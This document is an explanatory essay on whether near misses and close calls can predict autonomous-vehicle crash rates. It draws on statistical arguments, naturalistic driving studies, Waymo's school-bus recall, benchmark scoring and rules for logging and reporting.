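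Failures like A's may not be rare. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This doesn't show how many of those crashes happened without the margin narrowing first, but it is a reason not to treat a low count of close calls as proof of safety. Close passes are most informative about failures that a controller approaches gradually. Estimating a crash rate from the observed margins requires further assumptions about the tail of their distribution. Li and colleagues describe these assumptions as strong and hard to verify, even with extreme value theory, the statistical method designed for such estimates.

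### How much information a near miss adds

Li and colleagues make a mathematical case for using near misses when crashes are scarce. They treat each moment of driving as a trial that ends in a crash with average probability $p$, which they put between one in a billion and one in a million. Fisher information measures how much one trial can reveal about $p$, and it sets a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate $\hat p$. For $N$ independent trials,

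$$I(p) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \approx \frac{1}{p}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}}{p} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

The relative error of the estimated crash rate is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, where $Np$ is the expected number of crashes. Ten crashes give an error of about 32%, and a hundred give 10%, however many miles are driven without a crash. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 96 deaths comes from the same calculation, because 1.96 divided by the square root of 96 is 0.2, a 20% margin at 95% confidence.

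According to Li and colleagues, hidden causes make the problem worse. Whether two cars collide depends partly on road grip, the weather and the drivers' attention, which a log may record badly or not at all. Two recordings with identical positions and speeds can therefore end differently. Averaging over the unrecorded causes weakens the link between what a car did and whether it crashed, so each recording contains less information.

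Their remedy is to add the near misses that a crash-prediction model flags. If these make up a share $\alpha$ of all moments, they argue, the relative error changes as follows:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(p+\alpha)}}$$

If a billion moments include 10 crashes and 10,000 near misses, the crash rate, which the builders wanted, has a relative error of 32% when estimated from the crashes alone. Counting the near misses too gives a relative error of 1%, but for $p+\alpha$, the combined rate of crashes and near misses.

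To recover the crash rate, let $\varphi = p + \alpha$ be the combined rate and $q$ the share of those events that are crashes, so that $p = \varphi q$. If the builders estimate both $\varphi$ and $q$ from the same log, the squared relative errors add up:

$$\frac{1}{N\varphi} + \frac{1-q}{Np} \;=\; \frac{q}{Np} + \frac{1-q}{Np} \;=\; \frac{1}{Np}$$

The log gives a precise rate of dangerous moments, but it contains only 10 crashes from which to estimate how often such moments end in a crash, so the gain disappears completely.

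Near misses can make an estimate of crash risk more precise if reliable crash probabilities are available from another source, such as a good simulator. Suppose a model assigns each of 10,000 near misses a crash probability of 0.1%. These add up to 10 expected crashes, and if the model is right, this estimate can be much more precise than a count of actual crashes. If the true probability is 0.3%, the estimate is too low by a factor of three, and collecting more near misses narrows the error bar without correcting the estimate.

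Li and colleagues consider surrogate measures reliable for ranking how severe situations are, but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. Controller B has 17 times as many passes under 0.4 metres as controller A, but its chance of collision is 1,500 times as high, because about 2% of B's close passes would end in a collision, against 0.02% of A's. An engineer who assumed the same crash probability for every close pass would rank the controllers correctly but underestimate the difference in their risk by a factor of about 90.

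Near misses may still help in training, since a controller can learn from an example of a late but successful stop even if nobody knows how often such stops fail. Training a crash predictor on near misses it selected itself is more doubtful, because the predictor may learn to repeat its own mistakes.

### A good crash record and a stopped school bus

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

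Crash reporting rules differ for human drivers and automated vehicles, so the researchers read the reports that companies must file on crashes involving automation and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of crash involvements for highly automated vehicles in general definitely or possibly met that standard. The human figures include only crashes that the police recorded. Li and colleagues write that police reports miss 30 to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

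In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta on September 22, a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report. Its opening file listed one incident and no crashes or injuries, but the agency inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably occurred before.

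Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for making way for priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

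According to the filing, Waymo's own field monitoring caught the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such passes, and the company finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Waymo's system had reached 100 million miles in July, but those miles provided no evidence about a fault that appeared with the August release. Waymo found the fault by tracking bus passes, and a count of crashes after the release would not have revealed it.

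The absence of collisions was also weak evidence that the passes were safe. The Austin school district had counted 20 passes by early December, CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. If those passes were independent and equally risky, 20 without a collision would be compatible with a collision chance of up to 14% per pass. The real chance may have been tiny, since Waymo said in its filing that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working throughout. But that argument is based on how the car works, and 20 passes are far too few to test it.

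When Waymo announced the recall, it cited a record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It also declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts because it believed the fix was sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious fault in an uncommon situation, such as meeting a loading school bus, because these encounters make up only a small part of the miles driven.

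The passes continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a prompt asking a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport-accident investigator, records that six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles. The Waymo car's pass had a different immediate cause from the passes in the recall, and a count of passes would not show that difference. Because human drivers also passed the bus, such a count needs a human baseline, as a crash count does.

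NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, on November 6, 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and is meant to determine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Fewer citations could mean better driving, but the number of citations also depends on who is watching the buses.

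Many of these passes may not have been near misses. Claims Journal reports that in one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the road. The failure probability was plausibly high in that case, but it may have been close to zero in any pass with no child near the road. A log that recorded only low clearance or short time to collision (TTC) would have left out such passes, even though the same fault caused them. Rule violations should therefore be counted separately.

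A second Waymo case suggests that regulators will act on such counts. Between October 1 and November 9, 2026, the company's cars had 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, none involving a collision or injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones. The company stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

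### Scores that include closeness

Some driving benchmarks already give credit for keeping a margin. NAVSIM's basic score for a four-second plan is

$$\text{score} = C \cdot R \cdot \frac{5P + 5T + 2S}{12}$$

where $C$ is normally 0 after an at-fault collision and 1 otherwise, $R$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, $P$ measures progress, $T$ covers TTC and $S$ is passenger comfort. $T$ is 1 unless the car, projected forward at its current speed and heading, would hit something within about a second. nuPlan, an older closed-loop benchmark built from recorded drives, has a similar term with a threshold of 0.95 seconds and gives it 5 of the 16 points in its weighted average.

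A plan that avoids a collision but breaks the TTC limit therefore loses 42% of its NAVSIM score. This is better than counting collisions alone, but $T$ is also pass/fail. A TTC of 0.9 seconds gets the same mark as one of 0.1, and a TTC of 1.1 seconds gets the same mark as one of 10. The left turn with half a second to spare would probably get full marks, because by the time the oncoming car is a second away, the turning car is moving fast enough that its projected path clears the crossing point in time.

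Averaging the scores then obscures what the term measured. If a controller's plans are otherwise perfect, an average score of 95% could mean at-fault collisions in 5% of scenes or TTC violations in 12% of them. Builders need to see the separate terms to know which problem the controller has.

Liu and colleagues grade the situations in their Driver Licensing Test, which has 14 scenarios, including one in which another car cuts in ahead. They worked out how hard human drivers brake from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and used this to sort test cases by the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. The high-risk cases require a level of braking seen in fewer than 1% of the recorded cut-ins. The test leaves out cases that require harder braking than any human driver in the data managed, so it includes only situations that a reasonable driver might survive.

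Each case is still scored as crash or no crash. The tested system drives it three times and fails if it collides in any run, so a car that stops 5 centimetres short gets the same result as one that stops 5 metres short. Three clean runs are also very little evidence about a single case, because the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 63%. However, results from many neighbouring cases can show where failures begin. If a system passes every mid-risk cut-in but fails half of the high-risk ones, an overall pass rate would obscure that difference. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 scenarios according to the paper's abstract, and 8 according to its introduction.

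Evaluators of robot arms have also begun to give graded scores, though mainly for unfinished tasks. *RoboArena* (2025), by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, describes a network of laboratories that compare pairs of policies on real robots. Evaluators choose the better policy and give each a progress score from 0 to 100. A robot that lifts a cup and drops it just short of the shelf can score higher than one that never reaches the cup. These scores help identify near successes but are less useful for identifying near misses, because two robots that put the cup on the shelf have both completed the task, even if one almost knocked over the glass beside it.

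## Whether close calls predict failures

The case for predicting failures from close calls has four premises. Close calls are much more frequent than failures, they have the same causes, the two lie on one continuous scale of severity, and the people or software recording close calls do so without bias. Nearly all the evidence comes from human drivers. It supports the first premise, with some exceptions, but support for the other three is mixed at best.

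### How frequent they are

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study used cameras, radar and accelerometers to record about a year of ordinary driving in 100 cars around Washington, D.C. Software flagged moments such as hard braking and sharp swerves, and reviewers checked more than 110,000 of them. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) reports 69 crashes with complete data, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. In a near-crash, somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits to avoid contact. A crash was any measurable contact, including some tyre strikes, and only 12 of the 69 were reported to the police.

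SHRP 2, a much larger study, recorded about 3,400 drivers at six American sites between 2010 and 2013. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) analyses 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes from it, or fewer than four near-crashes per crash, compared with eleven in the 100-Car data. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. SHRP 2 counted a crash whenever even one tyre left the road unintentionally, according to *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024). At the other extreme, Guo and colleagues cite simulation studies with about 20,000 conflicts per crash. An engineer can get more close calls by relaxing the definition, but the extra ones are milder.

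The ratio also depends on the type of conflict, as these counts from the 100-Car study show.

| Conflict with | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Oncoming vehicle turning across the path | 2 | 27 | 14 |
| No other vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Object or obstacle | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |

Crashes outnumbered near-crashes for objects in the road. Left turns, seen from the oncoming car, produced only two crashes, but both were serious enough for a police report.

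A change in total near-crashes can misstate the change in total crashes, because the ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies by type of conflict. Suppose a better braking system halves both the near-crashes and the crashes with a vehicle ahead. Total near-crashes fall by 25%, but total crashes fall by only 11%. Counting each type of conflict separately avoids this error, but leaves very few events in some types.

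### Whether the causes are the same

Guo and colleagues give an example of when a surrogate fails. In a workshop, a machine often injures people's hands, and objects occasionally fall from the roof and kill someone. Making the machine safer would reduce the hand injuries but not the deaths. Heinrich's triangle has the same problem. Even if there were 29 minor injuries for every major one, preventing the minor ones would prevent major ones only if they shared causes.

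In the 100-Car data, Guo and colleagues found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes. Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors and near-crashes had 2.14. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash frequency. Combining near-crashes with crashes made the estimated danger of each risk factor more precise, but always lower than the estimate from crashes alone. They therefore recommend using near-crashes to find risk factors when crashes are scarce, and treat the combined estimate as a lower bound.

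In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, Knipling argues against both the triangle and the claim of common causes, partly with the same data. The mix of weather conditions was nearly identical in crashes and near-crashes (correlation 0.99), but the correlation was only 0.18 for the 54 kinds of action or event that triggered them. The weather result is weak evidence of a common cause, since most driving happens in ordinary weather. The difference in traffic is more informative, with 59% of crashes happening in light traffic compared with 32% of near-crashes.

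Guo and colleagues and Knipling disagree most sharply about drivers who did not react. Drivers reacted in 723 of 760 near-crashes but in only 45 of 68 crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues argue that failing to react determines how an event ends and is not a risk factor, so near-crashes remain usable for studying risk. Knipling replies that falling asleep or failing to see a hazard is a cause of the crash. In one study of lorries, a sleeping driver was the immediate cause of 1 in 915 recorded events, against 3.8% of serious lorry crashes. In another, events were 1.9 times as likely when observers rated the driver as less tired, so a fatigue study based on that count would wrongly conclude that tired drivers were safer.

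Knipling's argument is stronger. A near-crash by definition includes a successful evasive manoeuvre by somebody, so a collection of near-crashes will underrepresent cases in which nobody noticed the danger. But Knipling accepts that researchers could still compare hard braking in traffic with forward collisions in traffic, where the mechanism is plausibly the same.

Minor crashes can be a poor guide to serious ones too. In 2012, head-on collisions with a car that had crossed the centre line made up 0.2% of large-lorry crashes that only damaged property and 17.7% of fatal ones. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) is more favourable to near-crashes. It compares crashes with 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes that people had rated for severity. It supports using near-crashes to model events of moderate and high severity, but leaves their value for the most extreme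 crashes to future research.

### Extrapolating from close passes to contact

*Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) gives a reason to expect continuity between near-crashes and crashes. If the car ahead brakes in the same way, a rear-end near-crash becomes a crash when the following driver reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. But a great many events with a low time-to-collision end safely, and Li and colleagues trust surrogate measures only when those measures approach zero.

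Safe endings alone don't defeat the argument, because a forecast needs only a small, stable share of close passes to end in contact. Extreme value theory estimates that share from how quickly passes become rarer as they get closer. An engineer first chooses a threshold $u$, such as half a metre, and finds the share $p_u$ of runs with a smaller minimum clearance. For each of those runs, the excess $Y = u - d_{\min}$ measures how far below the threshold it went. The engineer then fits a generalised Pareto distribution:

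$$P(Y > y) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

For a wide class of distributions, excesses beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold come close to this form. The scale $\sigma$ is roughly the size of a typical excess, and the shape $\xi$ governs how fast the tail thins out. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A positive $\xi$ makes very close passes more common than that, while a negative one sets a limit, at $\sigma/|\xi|$ below the threshold, that no pass can exceed. Contact occurs when the excess equals $u$, so

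$$P(\text{collision}) = p_u\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Suppose 0.4% of runs come within 0.5 metres and the scale is 0.1 metres. Contact is then five scale lengths beyond the threshold.

| Shape $\xi$ | Share of close passes that end in contact | Collisions per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 4 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 27 |
| +0.1 | 1.7% | 69 |

Moving the shape from −0.1 to +0.1 raises the forecast about 18-fold, and at −0.2 a collision is impossible under the model. The shape is also hard to estimate, because its standard error with $n$ close passes is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$. Ten thousand runs would yield 40 close passes, so an estimated shape of zero would have a 95% range of roughly ±0.3. Even with the scale held fixed, forecasts across that range run from zero to about 190 per million.

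Narrowing the range to ±0.1 takes about 400 close passes, or 100,000 runs. If the true rate is 27 per million, that many runs would also produce two or three collisions. By the standard large-sample formulas, the forecast from close passes would have a standard error of about 45%, against 61% for counting the collisions. Counting collisions would reach the same precision with less than twice as many runs. The advantage of using close passes grows when collisions are rarer, but the forecast also becomes more uncertain. With a scale of 0.05 metres, the forecast falls to 0.2 per million, and one standard error is a factor of about eight in either direction.

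A stricter threshold matches the theory better but leaves fewer passes to fit. Analysts usually try several thresholds and look for a range in which the estimated shape stops changing.

More near-miss data will not improve crash predictions if small gaps are routine. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) analyses nine junctions in Dhaka, where 18 hours of video contained about 141,000 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle passed through the same spot within five seconds of each other. Police recorded 36 daytime crashes at those junctions in five years. The usual extreme-value formula gave a high crash risk in most traffic-signal cycles, but even a 1% risk per five-minute cycle would mean more than 500 daytime crashes a year at each junction. A small gap in Dhaka often reflects ordinary crossing, since a pedestrian who steps out just behind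 a passing bus leaves a tiny gap without coming close to being hit.

The researchers responded by subtracting each site's usual risk, plus an allowance for random variation. The remainder can pick out moments that are unusually dangerous for Dhaka, but it is no longer the probability of a crash.

### Which close calls enter the record

The 100-Car data also allowed a direct check, because the same cars supplied both the near-crashes and the crashes. Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud's *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies* examined events in which the instrumented car hit or nearly hit the vehicle ahead. Only 29 of the 384 near-crashes had radar data good enough to give a minimum TTC. An extreme-value distribution fitted to those 29 predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but 14 had occurred.

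The forecast was too low by a factor of more than 150. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-start traffic, whereas all the usable near-crashes happened at higher speeds. The recording rules probably contributed to this mismatch. The software flagged a short TTC to the vehicle ahead only if the car was also braking or accelerating hard, and a driver who creeps into the car in front may do neither. More than nine-tenths of the remaining near-crashes were then excluded because they lacked clean radar data.

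Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, call this a severe discrepancy. They also conclude, to their surprise, that the rear-end crashes in the study had little relevance for improving traffic safety. Bumps in a queue do not kill people, and near-crashes at speed may be more like the crashes that do. The study had too few serious rear-end crashes to check this.

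The team then tested whether suspected risk factors grew more extreme as TTC shrank. They found no sign of this for speed or for the time spent looking away from the road in a three-second window, but they did find it for glances away that overlapped with the developing conflict. With 29 events, the team could easily have missed a real effect, but the result gives little support to the idea that the closest near-crashes are simply more dangerous versions of the rest.

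Drivers' reactions distort the record in another way. McClafferty and Walker point out that people often brake or swerve harder than they need to, so a violent manoeuvre does not necessarily mean that a crash was close. A rule that counts hard braking as a near miss would record many for a controller that brakes harder than necessary, and might record none for one that failed to detect a cyclist.

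### Forecasts checked against real crashes

Some forecasts have done better than the one from the 100-Car study. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) used a 250,000-kilometre field test to estimate how often rear-end collisions would occur, with autonomous vehicles in mind. The estimate was reasonable when compared with crash statistics.

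Jonasson and colleagues describe two other checks. In the first, 117 recorded drives on a 2.3-mile stretch of an American highway produced a forecast of 12 road departures a year, while crashes involving a road departure averaged 1.8 a year. The figures may be compatible, since a car can leave the road without crashing. The second check used eight hours of observation at each of 12 junctions to forecast right-angle collisions. The chart of results leaves out one junction, whose forecast was 387, because the scale ends at 50. Jonasson and colleagues list this check as support for the method, with two question marks after it.

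In a more recent study, *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) filmed a pedestrian crossing in Athens for four hours and recorded 54 encounters close enough to use in fitting the tail of the distribution. Four statistical models gave between 0.17 and 1.90 crashes a year, an 11-fold spread. The observed rate was 0.57, and two of the models matched it almost exactly. This match seems to come from the calibration step that converted risk into crashes, because the uncertainty range around the best forecast is identical to the range around the observed rate. The spread between models is therefore more informative than the match.

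Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, forecast crash rates without observing any real conflicts. They simulated the weekday morning peak at five junctions in Leeds, England, using a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They ran five simulated hours per junction, fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the lowest time-to-collision (TTC) values in each hour, and averaged the resulting crash forecasts. At all five junctions, the average fell within the 95% range for the real crash rate. A rule-based driver model with default settings gave no usable forecast.

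The five correct forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem. The real rates were between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year, and the ranges around them were so wide that a guess of 1.5 for every junction would also have scored five out of five. When the researchers pooled the five hours before fitting, only three forecasts fell within range, and one dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. The method also treats every hour of the year as if it were a weekday morning peak. Forecasts like these may help rank junctions, but they are too unstable to be used to certify that a crash rate is below some limit.

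### When the driver is a learned controller

The simulated drivers in Leeds were learned models, and their crashes bore little relation to their close calls. At one junction, the forecast based on conflicts was about four crashes a year, but the model crashed 27 times in five simulated hours, a rate of 47,304 a year. At another junction it crashed once, and at the other three it never crashed. Liu, Prato and Markkula suggest that the training data contained many conflicts but hardly any crashes, so the model learned how people get into and out of conflicts but not how they crash. A learned controller can therefore have close calls that resemble those of human drivers but fail at a very different rate.

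A fleet of cars running the same software also lacks the differences between drivers that produced some of the best evidence that near-crashes predict crashes. In the 100-Car study, about 7% of drivers had many near-crashes and three or four crashes each. Knipling notes that a single trait, such as a tendency to speed, could explain both. The fleet's builders can therefore pool close calls across cars with less risk of error than traffic researchers face when pooling them across drivers. But they can't assume that a car with more close calls drives worse, because it may just operate on busier streets.

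*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied extreme value theory to near misses recorded by Waymo's sensors. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes the aim of this line of work as estimating crash risk on road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Estimating the controller's own risk is harder because its builders keep changing it.

The theory treats close passes as draws from one fixed distribution, but a software update can suddenly change that distribution, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. In the half-metre example, the builders need 100,000 runs to estimate the shape to within 0.1. If they release new software after 20,000 runs, they must either start again or show, with evidence other than a better average score, that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations that produced the close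 calls.

Perception failures are a more basic problem because the near misses they cause can go unrecorded. When a controller fails to detect a pedestrian, some episodes still end as near misses, because the pedestrian jumps back or happens to be half a metre to the side. Software will not record these near misses if it computes clearance from the controller's own list of detected objects, which does not include the pedestrian.

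Failures without warning also limit what a good forecast can establish. Suppose a controller completes 10,000 runs without a collision, and its close passes imply a rate of 27 collisions per million runs. That estimate excludes failures that give no warning, for which the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 300 per million. Collecting more close passes would make the estimate more precise but would not lower that upper limit.

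Builders can look for these failures before a close call happens by comparing the objects the controller detected with those found by a second sensor or by people reviewing the video. If the controller misses a pedestrian and the car passes four metres away, the event is not a near miss by any measure of clearance or TTC. The same missed detection could lead to a fatal collision if the pedestrian were in the car's path.

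## Logging close calls on deployed systems

A car has to save its record of a close call before newer data overwrite it. Suppose its sensors produce 100 megabytes a second after compression. Ten hours of driving produce 3.6 terabytes, too much for every car in a fleet to upload each day. The car therefore keeps only the last minute or so in a rolling buffer, memory in which new data replace the oldest. A trigger is a rule that makes the car save the buffer's contents. If the car saves the 30 seconds before the event and the 10 seconds after it, the clip takes up 4 gigabytes, which the car can upload when it returns to the depot.

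The length of the recording buffer limits what anyone can learn later. Thirty seconds of data is enough to study a left turn that went wrong in the last four seconds, but it may not show why the car was in the wrong lane. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulatory Text*, which sets rules for deploying automated vehicles, requires companies to certify that their cars store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Companies must keep the data for three years. This requirement covers only collisions, so a company could comply and still delete the data from every close call.

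### What sets off the recorder

Hard braking is the cheapest trigger because detecting it needs only an accelerometer. However, it misses close calls with road users the controller never detected, as does a trigger based on the car's own time-to-collision (TTC) estimates. A takeover trigger saves a clip whenever a human driver takes control, so it can catch mistakes the software doesn't detect, but it requires a human in the car.

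Another option is to run a second model on the same sensor data without letting it drive. The car saves a clip when the two disagree, for example when the second model detects a pedestrian and the driving model does not. The car saves nothing when both models make the same mistake, which is more likely if they were trained on the same data.

Companies mostly keep their triggers private. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed people from twelve organisations that work on automated driving. Some companies remotely set their cars to record particular events, such as overtaking in tunnels, and then wait for the fleet to encounter them. Others collect takeovers, bug reports and safety drivers' comments, or search data they have already stored. One team looked for a person lying on the ground, which might mean that a vehicle had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist.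 Because companies can change triggers remotely, a rise in the number of saved clips may reflect a new setting rather than worse driving.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that in one month a fleet brakes a million times in ordinary traffic and 1,000 times in close calls. Suppose also that peak deceleration is normally distributed, with a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s² in ordinary braking, and a mean of 5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s² in close calls. If reviewing a clip takes two minutes, the choice of deceleration threshold has these effects.

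| Save a clip above | Close calls saved | Close calls missed | False alarms | Clips that are close calls | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 909 | 91 | 158,700 | 0.6% | 5,300 hours |
| 4 m/s² | 748 | 252 | 22,800 | 3% | 780 hours |
| 5 m/s² | 500 | 500 | 1,350 | 27% | 62 hours |
| 6 m/s² | 252 | 748 | 32 | 89% | 9 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 m/s² captures about 250 more close calls, but adds 86 false alarms for each one. Lowering it from 4 to 3 adds more than 800 false alarms for each additional close call. Such low yields are realistic. In the 100-Car study, only about one in 130 of the moments reviewers checked was a crash or near-crash.

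Adding a second check usually helps more than refining the threshold. Suppose software discards any clip in which time to collision (TTC) never fell below 2 seconds, keeping 90% of the close calls and 5% of the false alarms. With the braking threshold at 4 m/s², reviewers would receive about 1,810 clips, including 673 close calls. They would have slightly less work than with a 5 m/s² threshold alone and would find a third more close calls. Real checks are less independent than this example assumes, because ordinary hard braking often comes with a short TTC too.

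The table can include missed close calls only because the example's inputs are invented. A real fleet would have to estimate that number by saving some clips that didn't set off any trigger. With the threshold at 5 m/s², 10,000 randomly chosen braking events below it would contain about five close calls, too few for a good estimate. Half of the missed close calls lie between 4 and 5 m/s², and 1,000 clips from that band would contain about 11. It therefore makes sense to sample most heavily just under the threshold and keep a smaller random sample for close calls that involved little or no braking.

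Somebody then has to decide what each clip shows. One of Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that raw recordings have no labels for critical incidents or failed takeovers, so analysts must define these themselves. Another described reviewing the images on which a model had failed, working out why, and checking whether it still failed after retraining. A third said there was no easy way to look up the 20 situations a vehicle handled worst.

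### Replaying a takeover

Engineers want to know what the controller would have done if the human had not taken over, which a clip of the takeover does not show. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo answered this question for its 2019 fleet around Phoenix, Arizona.

The simulator starts with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the driving software and computes where the car would have gone. If the simulated car never overlaps another road user's recorded position, the replay ends without contact.

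An overlap does not prove that a collision would have happened, because the other road user's recorded movements were a response to the human driver. In one of the paper's examples, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The human operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay, the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind drives through it because its recorded driver had no reason to brake. Waymo therefore replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how people react to a sudden hazard, including their response time and the limits of their braking and steering. If the two still collided, analysts estimated how severe the impact would have been.

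Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones in 6.1 million miles with trained operators and 65,000 miles without a human driver. Eight of the 47 were serious enough that an airbag deployed or would have. Five of those eight happened only in simulation, so a log of actual collisions would have left out most of the worst events. In nearly all of the 47, another road user made an error or broke a traffic rule.

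More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since 29 did lead to contact, there must have been at least 29,000 takeovers, or about one every 210 miles. The raw number of takeovers was therefore a poor measure of how many collisions the operators had prevented.

Schwall and colleagues call such results informative but not definitive. One weakness is that their model gave each road user a single response. Suppose the simulated car brakes to a stop and a driver following 1.2 seconds behind brakes equally hard. A model driver who always reacts after 1.0 second avoids the collision. If real drivers' reaction times average 1.0 second with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, about one in four would hit the car. Replays of a thousand such takeovers would show no collisions, when about 250 should be expected. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that probabilistic models can capture this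 variation but say they chose the simpler method for transparency.

Waymo also replayed each takeover with the software that was driving at the time. Using the newest version would have been misleading because Waymo had already improved it using those same takeovers. The recordings also went into a library of test scenarios for later versions. A companion document, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), describes how the company compared the collision rates estimated from such replays with human benchmarks. Waymo considered neither simulation nor real driving sufficient on its own.

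Waymo used these methods in 2020, when most of its miles still had a human at the wheel. A fully driverless fleet has no such takeovers, so it needs other triggers for logging close calls. Waymo, for example, found the school-bus fault behind its 2025 recall by monitoring how often its cars passed stopped buses.

### What regulators require

American federal rules do not require companies to report near misses. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away within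 five days, and many lesser crashes monthly. An event counts as a crash only if there is a physical impact, but a car that causes two others to collide counts as involved even if it touches neither.

NHTSA considered requiring reports of near misses, or of successful automated interventions without contact, but declined. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, it told commenters that such reports would add to the burden on industry. The agency expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems and allows two hours for each report. At eleven near-crashes per crash, the ratio in the 100-Car data, reporting near misses in the same way would take about 119,000 hours a year, six times the programme's present total. The objection is reasonable if people write the reports, but weaker if software fills them in from data the cars have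 already recorded, or if only the closest calls must be reported.

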